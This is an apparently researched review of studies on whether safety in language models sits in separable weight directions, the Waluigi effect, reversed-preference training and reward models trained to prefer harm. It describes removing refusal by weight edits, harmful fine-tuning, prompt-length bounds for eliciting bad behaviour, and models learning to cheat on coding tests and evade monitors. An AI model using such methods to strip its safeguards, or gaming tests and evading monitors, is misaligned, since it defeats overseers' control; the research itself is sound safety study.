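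Two checks on the smaller Qwen models make it unlikely that general damage or blanket refusal explains the changes in harmfulness. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test stayed within a point across all projections, and the models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless requests. Projecting one layer at a time didn't separate math from harm in any of the ten layers tested either.

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that selective removal is impossible. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that directions ranked by their size in the alignment update are a poor filter. Directions chosen another way might work better.

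### Measuring the overlap of two updates

The team also compared updates directly, without going through the alignment subspace. For each update they took the smallest set of leading output directions that accounts for a chosen share of its squared length. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two such sets, with k₁ and k₂ directions, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

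The numerator is the sum of the squared inner products between each direction in one set and each direction in the other. The score is 0 if the two subspaces are at right angles, and 1 if they are identical or one contains the other. Two random subspaces with 100 directions each, in a space of 4,000 dimensions, would score 0.025 on average.

Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. The strongest overlap was between math training and harmful training, except in the team's own safety-trained models, where it was between math training and safety training. The team calls this exception even more counterintuitive. The overlap between harmful training and alignment was never the strongest in any layer of any model. The team argues that a real safety subspace should appear in both, since they change safety in opposite ways.

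The math and harmful updates may overlap partly because their training setups are similar. Both start from the same aligned model and use the same optimizer and learning rate, while the developers' alignment training started from the base model and used different data and settings. A shared setup can make two updates overlap considerably, as with the adapters in *Persona Cartography*. Comparing two unrelated harmless fine-tunes of the same model would show how much overlap to expect from the shared setup.

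The results for activations were similar. The team ran 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of math problems and two of harmful or toxic text, and compared the main directions of the resulting activations. The directions for math and harmful prompts overlapped more than expected by chance, and in some cases more than those for the two harmful datasets did.

### Same directions, opposite signs

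These scores don't measure whether two updates change the weights in the same direction. Suppose a model has only two weights and the leading alignment direction is (1, 0). The table compares two possible harmful updates with the same useful update.

| Case | Useful update | Harmful update | Squared length kept, each | Overlap | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sign | (3, 1) | (3, -1) | 90% | 0.64 | 0.8 |
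| Opposite signs | (3, 1) | (-3, 1) | 90% | 0.64 | -0.8 |

In the second case, suppose that math improves as the first weight increases and harmfulness increases as that weight decreases. The kept part of the useful update is (3, 0), which improves math. The kept part of the harmful update is (-3, 0), which makes the model more harmful. An experimenter would find both effects along the alignment direction, even though moving forward along it improves math and *reduces* harm. In the first case, moving forward could increase both. The projection keeps the sign of each update, but the overlap score removes it by squaring.

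Ponkshe and colleagues compare harmful training with the negated alignment update, -Δ_A, but for the same reason, the score would not change if they used Δ_A.

In real weight matrices, updates within the same subspace can differ even more. Projecting onto an output direction u keeps every piece of the form uaᵀ, whatever the input pattern a. A math update uaᵀ and a harmful update ubᵀ therefore both lie entirely inside the subspace, though they may write to u in response to completely different inputs. If a and b are unit vectors, the cosine similarity between the two updates is a·b, which can be anything from -1 to 1.

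The study contains one signed comparison, between the base and aligned models. Going from the base model to the aligned one adds the full alignment update, Δ_A. This raised math accuracy and lowered harmfulness in all five models. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, math accuracy rose from 21% to 47% and harmfulness fell from 3.27 to 1.55. Going back from the aligned model to the base therefore lowers math accuracy and raises harmfulness. The alignment update as a whole moves the two behaviors in opposite directions, which is hard to reconcile with a direction that strengthens both.

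The individual leading directions could still behave differently from the whole update. One could test this by adding a single piece, such as σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, to the aligned model, separately subtracting it at the same strength, and measuring math performance and harmfulness in each case.

Other researchers have compared gradients, which do have a sign. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) scores the conflict between safety and usefulness in each attention head as (1 - cos)/2, where cos is the cosine similarity between the two gradients. For the table above, this score is 0.1 in the same-sign case and 0.9 in the opposite-sign case, so it distinguishes the two cases, which the overlap score cannot. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the gradients for a user's task and for safety had a negative inner product in a large fraction of training steps. At least in those steps, useful training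 would partly push against safety, as harmful training does. However, two unrelated gradients have a negative inner product about half the time, so the strength of this evidence depends on how far above half the fraction is and how strongly the gradients oppose each other.

Math and harm are not opposites, so even a clear result about them would not settle whether directions that improve a behavior also improve its opposite. The relevant pair in this study is alignment training, which pushes toward refusing, and harmful training, which pushes toward complying. Their overlap was weaker than the overlap between math and harm, and it also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the two updates point in the same direction or in opposite ones.

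### General sensitivity

Ponkshe and colleagues explain their results by sensitivity. They argue that a weight change of a given size along the leading alignment directions has a large effect on behavior, whatever the training is for. In their view, alignment training used these directions because they are effective, and math training and harmful training benefit from them for the same reason. If so, restricting an update to these directions would control how much behavior changes, but not whether it improves or worsens.

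This fits the advantage over random directions, but the advantage was larger for harm than for math. Harmful fine-tuning may partly undo alignment by reversing changes that alignment training made along these directions. That effect would depend on the sign of the update and would add to the general one. However, the difference is only weak evidence because math accuracy and the five-point harmfulness score are on different scales.

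Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, give sensitivity a mathematical form. They assume that the aligned model is already optimal for a safety skill. At an optimum the slope is zero, so for a small weight change Δθ the loss of that skill is approximately

½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small weight changes alter the model's output probabilities. Suppose F is 100 along one direction and 1 along another. For a move of 0.1, the quadratic term ½ΔθᵀFΔθ is 0.5 along the first direction and 0.005 along the second. Replacing Δθ with -Δθ changes neither value, so the effect is purely even, and pushing either way along a sensitive direction makes the model less safe. This is nearly the reverse of the idea that both signs could improve a behavior.

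This argument depends heavily on the optimality assumption. An aligned model that scores 2.80 for harmfulness clearly has room to become safer, and if the slope is not yet zero, a small update in one direction helps while the reverse update hurts. The even formula probably describes a model near the bottom of the harmfulness scale better than one in the middle.

Springer and colleagues also prove that training can drift into sensitive directions even if it starts at right angles to them. Under their conditions, the drift early in training grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and the loss grows with the square of the drift, so doubling the time multiplies their lower bound on the loss by 16. In experiments on two small models, they computed the score ΔθᵀFΔθ for seven fine-tuning datasets, using a random projection to save memory. With full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated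 datasets that damaged safety from those that did little harm. With LoRA, it showed no clear pattern, which they suggest may be because LoRA changes the model's leading directions.

### Safety in narrower structure

Several researchers have found safety-related structure that is narrower than the alignment subspaces. *Improve Safety Training of Large Language Models with Safety-Critical Singular Vectors Localization*, by Gu, Wang and Mao, describes singular vectors that contribute only to safety, which directly contradicts Ponkshe and colleagues. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) argues that LoRA training on refusals uses directions roughly at right angles to those the original weights rely on, which would explain why the training reduces general ability so little.

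*Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that the gradients from refusal examples lie in a small subspace, and that the gradient from one general example points in nearly the same direction as the gradient from the whole set. Training on that single example restored the safety of fine-tuned models without reducing their usefulness. I'd be cautious about treating this subspace as the location of safety, because most refusals begin in much the same way, and their gradients could agree only because they all teach the same opening words.

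Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, agree that safety is spread across a model's ordinary weights, but find it more concentrated in other coordinates. They record a layer's input activations on harmful prompts paired with refusals, find the directions along which these vary most, and rewrite the weights in terms of those directions. In Llama 2 7B, ordinary fine-tuning gave an average score of 53.8 across four kinds of attack, where lower is safer. Freezing the 10% of original weights most important to safety reduced this to 34.0, and freezing 50% reduced it to 18.4. In the new coordinates, freezing 10% reduced it to 14.7.

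These coordinates describe a layer's inputs, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues projected onto its outputs. Both findings can be true if safety depends more on which inputs a layer responds to than on the directions of its outputs. However, freezing a coordinate blocks movement both ways, so this result doesn't distinguish the effects of moving in each direction either.

Ordinary activation directions may also mix several features. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It proves, under its assumptions about how features combine, that methods using these features can recover a safety subspace to any desired accuracy, while methods using the original activations always leave some error. If those assumptions hold, failing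 to find the subspace in the original activations would be weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* finds several directions in the activation changes that safety fine-tuning produces in Llama 3 8B. One dominant direction controls refusal. Smaller ones represent features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories, and can promote or suppress the dominant one. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a steering vector can control refusal in a particular model, but they dispute the stronger claim that there is a stable subspace that is specific to safety and survives further training.

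The strongest contrary evidence comes from individual weights. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that help a model write harmful answers. They multiplied each weight by the gradient of the loss on such answers and kept the sign. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of -0.2 scores -0.1, so setting it to zero would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. They excluded weights with positive scores, which suppress harmful answers, and weights that mattered for ordinary tasks. Of the remaining weights, they set to zero those that contributed most to harmful answers.

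Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers under jailbreaks and left most other abilities largely intact. In an 8-billion-parameter model, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights. Weights found using malware requests also mattered for hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The same method could not separate factual knowledge from other abilities, so it doesn't make every behavior look separable.

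A chosen set of weights is a linear subspace, so this result counts against the broad conclusion that no subspace is specific to safety, but it is compatible with the narrower finding about leading alignment directions. The smallest subspace that Ponkshe and colleagues tested keeps 1% of the output directions. In a square matrix with 4,096 rows, that still leaves about 164,000 numbers free to change, so a few important weights could easily go unnoticed.

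Scale and training may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Orgad and colleagues found clearer separation in larger models and in aligned ones. Their main models have 8 to 32 billion parameters, compared with 1 to 7 billion for Ponkshe and colleagues. In one series of training checkpoints, separation beyond refusal appeared only from the DPO stage onward. But DPO doesn't seem to be sufficient, because Ponkshe and colleagues saw no separation in a 1-billion-parameter Llama they trained with it.

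The separation was not perfect. The edited models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless questions about finance. They could still recognize harmful requests and explain the danger, and fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored their ability to answer such requests.

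## Training a model on reversed preferences

Training a model toward one behavior might make it easier for someone other than the developer to later train or prompt it toward the opposite. The idea that this usually happens is called the Waluigi effect. Researchers have since given it two mathematical treatments and tested it in a few experiments.

### Nardo's conjecture

Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-Post)*, conjectured that once training has given a chatbot a desirable property, users can more easily elicit the exact opposite. Waluigi is the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's hero Luigi. Nardo treats a chatbot as a mixture of possible characters, some of which have the desired property (Luigis) and some of which only pretend to (Waluigis).

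One of Nardo's three arguments is that rules and violations appear together in text. A forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that people there have been discussing them, and a model could learn this pattern and apply it to new rules. Another is that politeness and honesty take a lot of information to describe, but reversing them only takes a change of sign, so a model that has already located the polite character needs little more information to find the rude one. The third is that heroes in stories tend to come with villains who have the inverted traits, as the dog-loving couple in *101 Dalmatians* does with Cruella de Vil.

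Nardo also conjectured that long conversations drift toward Waluigis, because a Waluigi can pretend to be polite, but a single rude reply rules out a character who is always polite. Critics answered with a calculation. Suppose Luigi always answers A, Waluigi answers A or B with equal probability, and the two start out equally likely. Each A then doubles the odds in favor of Luigi, and the chance that a B ever appears is 50%, even in an endless conversation. The drift returns if the model sees only the last ten answers, because the odds can then never exceed 1,024 to 1, so a B eventually appears and rules out Luigi. Longer context windows should therefore weaken the drift.

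The main conjecture drew two objections. The first was that the evidence was thin. Much of it came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which turned hostile toward some users in early 2023, and poor fine-tuning could explain the hostility. Models were also becoming more capable, which by itself lets them follow stranger jailbreak prompts.

The other objection was that the conjecture confused skill with inclination. A friendly model has to recognize unfriendliness to avoid it, so it may well be better at acting unfriendly on request. That skill doesn't make the model easier to shift toward unfriendliness, especially since preference training presents unfriendly answers as ones to avoid.

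The information argument is also weaker for simple traits. A pretrained model already has a concept of rudeness, so training it to be polite does little to make the rude character easier to find. The argument fits elaborate characters better, but these often have no single opposite. The opposite of a Christian preacher, for example, could be an atheist or a Satanist.

### What a prompt can bring out

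A year before the bounds on steering, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned the idea of a mixture into a theorem. They write the probability P that a model gives to any text as

P = αP₋ + (1 - α)P₊

Here P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone adds a prompt. An attacker builds a prompt from sentences that P₋ would produce. On average, each sentence raises the log-odds of the bad component by at least some amount k, which measures how distinguishable the two components are. About log(1/α)/k sentences therefore bring the components level. The full theorem guarantees that there is a prompt that works with

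(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)/k

sentences, where ε is how far the model's behavior score may remain from the bad component's. With log(1/α) = 20, k = 5 and ε = 0.1, five sentences are enough, even though the bad component started with a weight of about two in a billion.

According to the theorem, making a behavior rare without removing it still leaves some prompt that can elicit it. This doesn't imply that alignment training makes the behavior easier to elicit. If k stays the same, a smaller α means the attacker needs a longer prompt. The theorem also assumes the model has a bad component that behaves badly after every prompt and stays distinguishable from the good one however long the prompt becomes, which may not be true of real models.

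Training shortens the prompt only if k rises enough to outweigh the fall in α. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that k does rise. They fine-tuned models to behave badly, used them as stand-ins for P₋, and estimated that k was about five times larger for a chat model trained with human feedback than for a pretrained one.

Ignoring the constant terms, a fivefold rise in k shortens the required prompt unless log(1/α) also rises at least fivefold. If the bad component has a weight of 5% in the pretrained model, log(1/α) is 3 and the break-even value for the chat model is 15. The estimates for Llama models run from 18 to 30, so the chat model would need a longer prompt than the pretrained model. If the pretrained weight were 0.1%, the break-even value would be about 35, and the chat model would need a shorter prompt.

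Wolf and colleagues report that bad behavior is easy to provoke in pretrained models, which makes the first case more plausible. They conjecture that human feedback makes bad behavior more accessible, but leave the question open. In their test, Llama 2 13B Chat stopped being agreeable after roughly three disagreeable sentences, or about four when it was given a standard aligning prompt.

### Luigi and Waluigi as components

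Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, give a theorem closer to Nardo's conjecture, in which strengthening Luigi also strengthens Waluigi. They combine the components by multiplying them instead of adding them. Each component is a probability distribution raised to the power of its weight, and the weights sum to 1. In logarithms, the model is then a weighted sum of its components. If component i's weight changes by a small amount Δwᵢ, the log-probability of each outcome changes by approximately

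Δw₁v₁ + Δw₂v₂ + …

where vᵢ is the component's own log-probability for that outcome, shifted so that its average under the model is zero.

Suppose training raises Luigi's weight but can change the model's overall behavior only slightly. If the extra weight would move the model past that limit, either components that partly agree with Luigi must lose weight or components that oppose it must gain weight to cancel the excess. If the components that partly agree can't lose weight, an opposing component must gain weight.

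For example, if Luigi's vector has length 1, its weight rises by 0.2, and the total change is limited to 0.05, the other components have to contribute at least 0.15 in the opposite direction. If Waluigi's inner product with Luigi is -0.5, Waluigi's weight has to rise by at least 0.3.

Lee and colleagues state this conclusion for a model in which Waluigi is the only component opposed to Luigi and no other component loses weight. This case can't occur as stated, because the weights must keep the same total. If Luigi gains 0.2 and no other component loses weight, Waluigi has to lose at least 0.2. The argument does work if a neutral component, at right angles to Luigi, can lose weight. In the example, it could lose 0.5, with 0.2 going to Luigi and 0.3 to Waluigi.

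The most important assumption is the limit on total change, which describes training that raises Luigi's weight yet barely changes the model. If training makes the model behave more like Luigi, nothing needs to cancel the increase in Luigi's weight. Lee and colleagues justify the limit partly by the penalty that developers often use to keep a model close to its starting point. But a training run could satisfy that penalty by raising Luigi's weight less, without raising Waluigi's at all. Lee and colleagues present the theorem as a theoretical baseline, and its components need not match any persona or circuit in a real model.

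A second theorem shows that, for small changes of a given size, bringing Waluigi out and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) similarly claims that eliciting a trait during training can suppress it afterward.

### How fast models learn flipped labels

Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, ran an early experiment on reversing preferences. They used personas such as "agreeableness", each with 500 statements that fit it and 500 that don't. The model was asked whether it would say each statement, and they used DPO to train it to answer "Yes" to the fitting statements and "No" to the rest. To reverse the preference, they swapped the labels and trained the model on them without a separate reward model.

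Their theory depends on how distinguishable the two kinds of statement are, meaning the distance between their average representations in the model's last layer. If DPO trains only the output weights that follow, the theorem bounds how far those weights can move in t steps:

change in weights ≤ 6β′ηt · d^(Δ - 1/2)

Here d is the number of dimensions, d^Δ is the distance between the two averages, η is the learning rate and β′ is a rescaled DPO setting. The bound is proportional to both the distance and the number of steps. An upper bound can't show that learning is faster, but another theorem gives a minimum rate at which the model's decision boundary turns toward a nearly optimal one if the statements of each kind cluster tightly enough.

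Let b be the vector from the average non-fitting statement to the average fitting one. The first training update is proportional to b, and the average improvement it produces is proportional to |b|². Doubling the distance between the two averages makes the improvement four times as large, because it doubles both the update and the effect of any given update.

Swapping the labels replaces b with -b, which leaves |b|² unchanged. A model that separates the two kinds of statement more widely should therefore learn either labeling faster.

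After Im and Li used DPO to train Llama 2 7B on a persona, the two kinds of statement generally moved further apart and clustered more tightly. When they then trained the aligned model and the base model on flipped labels, the loss fell much faster for the aligned model, as the theory predicts. They found the same with Mistral 7B, and with a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers.

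If wider separation is the cause, the aligned model should be quicker to learn any labels that divide the statements in the same way, not just the reversed ones. Training it a second time on the original labels would test this.

The loss curves also don't show which model reached the opposite behavior first. For each pair of answers, the DPO loss is

-log σ(β(r - r_ref))

where σ is the S-shaped function that turns log-odds into a probability, r is the model's log-odds in favor of the answer that training prefers, and r_ref is the same quantity for a fixed reference model. Suppose the base model is indifferent between two answers and the aligned model favors the original one by 4. If each run uses its own starting model as the reference, both start with a loss of log 2, or 0.69, and the loss depends only on how far each model has moved. After both move by 3 toward the flipped answer, their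 losses are equal. But the base model now favors the flipped answer by 3, while the aligned model still favors the original by 1.

If both runs instead use the base model as the reference, the aligned model starts with a higher loss and a steeper slope, so part of the faster fall in its loss comes from where it starts. Larger gradients could also contribute, but Im and Li used AdamW in these runs, which rescales each step and so removes some of that effect.

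The experiment on human preferences gives a more direct measure. The aligned model's gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected answers came close to the base model's within the first 100 steps, so the alignment was quick to undo. For the opposite behavior to have become easier to train, the aligned model would also have to overtake the base model.

Another possible explanation for a quick return to the base model is that models tend to revert toward the distribution they learned in pretraining, as *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) proposes. This doesn't require alignment training to have taught them anything about the opposite behavior. The paper compares training an earlier version of a model on the next stage's data with training a later version on the previous stage's data. Going backward gave a lower training loss for every model and dataset tested.

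Reversal seems to have a larger effect after stronger alignment. In *Emulated Disalignment* (2024), the safer an aligned model was, the more harmful its computed reversal was.

### Opposing reinforcement learning after character training

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (November 2026) measured behavior instead of loss. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, they first trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favor America. The last two are useful for measurement because the original model has neither preference.

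The character training used synthetic documents about the rules, then example answers that followed them, and finally reinforcement learning in which another model judged the trained model's answers against the constitution. The team made three versions of the constitution. One gave no reason for the rules, one presented them as assigned, and one derived the other four rules from the pro-America rule.

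They then used reinforcement learning to reward breaking a rule. In one experiment, the model earned rewards for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems, but still had to refuse the same requests in plain form. The original model's rate of harmful answers to new math-style requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The character-trained models reached 60% in the same number of steps and had roughly caught up by step 120. When the team kept rewarding adherence to the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65%.

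The earlier training temporarily slowed reversal instead of making it easier. A model whose constitution lacked the rule against harm was slowed about as much, so the delay wasn't specific to the value being reversed. Having learned to avoid harm therefore seems neither to have helped the model learn the opposite nor to have given it much special protection.

The different starting points complicate this comparison, because the character-trained models gave almost no harmful answers before the opposing training. If their initial rate was 1%, their rise to 60% was a change of 5.0 in log-odds, compared with 4.0 for the other models' rise from 8% to 82%. By that measure, the character-trained models would have changed more in the same 60 steps, even though they still gave fewer harmful answers afterward.

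The same distinction could reconcile these results with those of Im and Li. An aligned model may change faster when trained on reversed preferences and still take longer to reach the opposite behavior, because it starts further away. The measurement by Khursheed and colleagues is more relevant to how much training it takes to reach a fixed level of bad behavior, and it is evidence against the Waluigi effect.

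The other experiment rewarded cheating on programming tasks. The team tested the models on tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to cheat, and mixing in judge-graded questions about the constitution did not reduce the cheating. But on short text tasks unlike the training environments, they cheated only about half as often as the original model, so some of the character training persisted where the new rewards didn't directly oppose it.

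The earlier training also changed how the models justified breaking the rules. In the math experiment, 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers followed reasoning that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% of the original model's. One character-trained model dismissed a shiv as "just a small weapon". After the models were trained on the programming tasks, monitoring models also caught fewer of the character-trained models' hacks on one of the two benchmarks, apparently because those models cheated on tasks where cheating is harder to spot. These differences matter for safety, but they concern the form of the bad behavior, not how easily a model learns it.

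The team trained only one 20-billion-parameter model, using LoRA adapters, and did only one character-training run per constitution. The reversal was also narrow, since harmful answers to plain requests barely increased in the original model. The training therefore taught that model more of an exception to refusing than an opposite character. Rewarding harmful answers to every kind of request might interact differently with the earlier training.

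### Reversing behavior without reversing weights

Training can also restore a behavior without retracing the change that removed it. In August 2026, *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* reported what happened when researchers built steering into the weights of five models and then fine-tuned them. To suppress refusals, they took the unit direction u associated with refusing and edited the matrices W that write to the residual stream:

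W′ = W - a·uuᵀW

With a = 1, this removes everything the matrices write along u, and smaller values of a remove part of it. The edit cut the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%.

Fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset, in which only about 0.1% of the examples were refusals, brought the rate back up to 61%. On average, the edit lost 69% of its effect. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the rate was 7%, and the edit had lost only 2% of its effect. The two procedures used different data and settings, so these results don't show that one method preserves the edit better than the other.

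The amount of opposing data may matter more. A second edit, which made answers shorter, kept 73% of its effect on average after the same fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning data contained little that directly opposed short answers. Results varied widely between models, however. SOLAR-10.7B lost the effects of both edits completely, while Llama-3-8B kept 56% of the refusal edit's effect and its answers became even shorter.

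Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of any edit to the weights, even in models that had started refusing again. Its updates were 2.9 times larger along the edited direction than along random directions, but they were nearly at right angles to the pattern that would have undone the edit, with an average cosine similarity of 0.071. The models must have recovered refusal in some other way, which the study does not identify.

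An update that reverses a behavior therefore need not be the negative of the update that produced it. These models probably also recovered quickly because they had already learned to refuse, much as the robot policy quickly relearned to open a drawer. Testing whether the edit itself made refusal easier or harder to learn would require giving the same fine-tuning to a model that had never learned to refuse.

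## Reward models with the sign or the labels reversed

Im and Li swapped preference labels and trained the language model on them directly. Developers who fit a reward model first can reverse either the labels used to train it or the sign of its finished scores. The two reversals are equivalent for ranking answers, but they can have very different effects when developers train a language model on the scores.

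### An exact symmetry in ranking

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses, the probability that a beats b is

σ(r(a) - r(b))

If answer a scores 2 and answer b scores 0.5, a beats b with probability σ(1.5), or 82%. Negating both scores changes this to σ(-1.5), or 18%, which was the original probability that b beats a. So a reward model that picks the better of two answers 90% of the time will pick the worse one 90% of the time once its scores are negated.

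Training has the same symmetry. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, give the usual loss as -log σ(r(chosen) - r(rejected)). Swapping every label and negating r leaves this loss unchanged. They also say that such a model computes its score by multiplying the activations at the last word position by a learned vector w, the scalar head. Replacing w with -w would make a model that identifies good answers identify bad ones just as accurately.

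This is the purest example of the third reading, but only for recognizing good and bad answers, which is a different skill from writing a bad answer well. The symmetry also covers only pairs. Suppose a reward model always gives the top score to the one sound answer among four and orders the other three at random. It always picks the best answer, but after negation it picks the worst only a third of the time. This difference matters for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI study, because its labelers chose the best of four continuations and their choices gave no direct information about which of the other three was worst.

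### Where the symmetry ends

A language model trained on the scores (the policy) usually pays a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Ziegler and colleagues used

R(y) = r(y) - β log(π(y)/ρ(y))

where π is the policy, ρ is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from ρ. The policy with the highest average R is

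π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, one can rewrite the average of R as β log Z minus β times the KL divergence from π* to π. The divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so no other policy does better.

Suppose there are three possible responses and β = 1.

| Response | Reference | Reward | Trained on r | Trained on -r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
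| Good | 0.60 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| Neutral | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Bad | 0.10 | -2 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The fourth column is calculated by multiplying the reference probabilities by e¹, e⁰ and e⁻², which gives 1.63, 0.30 and 0.014, then dividing each product by their sum.

Negating the reward exactly reverses the change in log-odds. The reference model favors the good response over the bad one by 6 to 1. Training on r multiplies those odds by e³, about 20, and training on -r divides them by the same number. The changes in probability are not symmetric. Training on r raises the good response's probability by 0.24, while training on -r lowers it by 0.42, and both make the neutral response less likely. With the same β, the policy trained on -r also moves almost five times as far from the reference, with a KL divergence of 0.77 compared with 0.16.

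The formula rules out one version of the first reading, in which a policy that fully optimizes such a reward produces both the best and the worst response more often. The lowest-scoring response always loses probability, because its factor exp(r/β) is below the average factor Z. Real training stops short of the optimum, so this result is a baseline and doesn't guarantee how a trained policy will behave.

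### Why the negated optimum can be nonsense

The table leaves out nonsense, which every language model produces occasionally. Suppose nonsense makes up 0.1% of the reference model's output, taken from the good response's share, and the reward model scores it at -8. Training on -r multiplies its weight by e⁸, about 3,000. The resulting policy writes nonsense 70% of the time and the competent bad response only 17%. If the reward model had scored nonsense at -1 instead, the policy trained on -r would write it about 0.2% of the time.

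Ordinary training would hardly reveal which of those scores the reward model had given nonsense, since nonsense would be extremely rare with either one. Developers therefore have little reason to make the lowest scores accurate. The labels don't help much either, because labelers mostly compare responses that the reference model is likely to write. The reward model has to extrapolate to score responses that the reference model rarely writes.

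The low score for nonsense may also be accurate. If labelers reward helpfulness, gibberish should score below a fluent wrong answer because it is less helpful, and a policy trained on the negated score should produce gibberish. Such training would produce competent bad answers only if they scored lower than nonsense, or low enough that the reference model's much higher probability of writing them made up the difference.

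### A sign error at OpenAI

Ziegler and colleagues reversed a reward by accident. They were training GPT-2 to continue text with positive sentiment when a code change flipped the sign of the reward. They write that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model learned to write natural-sounding text with negative sentiment. Because their instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, the model soon produced only sexually explicit text. The researchers noticed the problem only after the run had finished.

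The fluent output suggests that the penalty still had its normal effect, perhaps because the bug reversed it twice, once on its own and once as part of the total. If both terms of R had simply changed sign, the policy would have earned a bonus for leaving ordinary language. The continuations were 24 word fragments long, from a vocabulary of 50,257. For random strings of that length, log(1/ρ) averages at least 260, so even with β = 0.1 the bonus would have been about 26 points on a reward scale with a standard deviation of 1, and gibberish would have scored far higher than fluent text.

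On that interpretation, the episode fits the account above. The penalty kept the text natural, and the instructions made clear what labelers should rate lowest. But this is one anecdote about one small model, and it shows a reversed propensity. Nobody measured whether training with the correct sign would also have made the model better at writing the lowest-rated kind of text on request.

### Training a reward model to prefer harm

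Reversing the labels on a small set of examples has a different effect from negating every score. In October 2026, Puri and Prakash tested whether this reversal causes emergent misalignment in two open reward models from Skywork, one built on Llama 3.1 8B and one on Qwen3 8B. Emergent misalignment, which earlier work had found in language models, occurs when training on one narrow kind of harmful example makes a model behave badly much more broadly.

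Each training set had 1,000 pairs of answers from a single field, medicine or finance. One answer in each pair gave plausible but harmful advice, the other gave sound advice, and the labels marked the harmful one as better. In one pair, about a two-year-old who has just had a first seizure, the answer marked as better says there is usually no need to rush to an emergency department. The test used 799 pairs from eight fields. A different language model wrote them so that the reward models couldn't succeed by recognizing the style of the training pairs.

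Before training, neither reward model preferred the harmful answer in any test pair. The team also trained the corresponding language models on the same 1,000 pairs, either to imitate the harmful answers or with DPO on both answers. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the harmful answer.

| Base model and training field | Language model, untouched | Imitation | DPO | Reward model, retrained |
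|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, medicine | 24.8 | 54.2 | 66.8 | 87.6 |
| Llama, finance | 24.8 | 56.1 | 71.2 | 97.6 |
| Qwen, medicine | 22.5 | 46.3 | 30.0 | 91.5 |
| Qwen, finance | 22.5 | 47.4 | 30.9 | 95.7 |

Puri and Prakash conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than language models. The gap is large, but the test is biased toward that conclusion. The reward models were trained and tested on the same score. The language models were trained with DPO, which, as in Im and Li's runs, rewards only movement from the starting point, but the test measured which answer had the higher probability per word. A language model can move toward the harmful answer and still give the sound one the higher probability.

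The retrained reward models were also far from exact reversals of the originals. On RewardBench 2, a general test that mostly involves picking the best of four answers, the Llama model scored 83.8% before training and about 79% after. An exact reversal would have ranked the best answer last wherever it had been first, so the score would have collapsed. On open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the Llama model preferred harmful answers in 17% of pairs after medical training and 37% after financial training. It learned something closer to a preference for bad advice than to a general preference for harm.

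### Compression and rotation

As a control, the team trained the same reward models on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the labels favored the politer one. The Llama control preferred harmful answers in only 9.5% of test pairs, but it scored sound answers just 3.0 points above harmful ones on average, down from 37.1 in the original model. The model trained on harmful medical data scored harmful answers 2.6 points higher than sound ones. The control therefore showed about 86% of that model's shift toward harmful answers, although it was trained on no harmful data.

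The activations show the same two components. An answer's score is positive when its final activation is less than 90° from the scalar head. In the original Llama model, sound answers averaged 77.9° from the head and harmful ones 92.8°, a difference of 14.9°. In the control, the difference shrank to 1.2° but kept its sign. In the harmful runs, it reversed, to between -1.1° and -1.4°. The scalar head rotated by less than half a degree, so the model came to score harmful answers higher because the answers' representations moved relative to the head.

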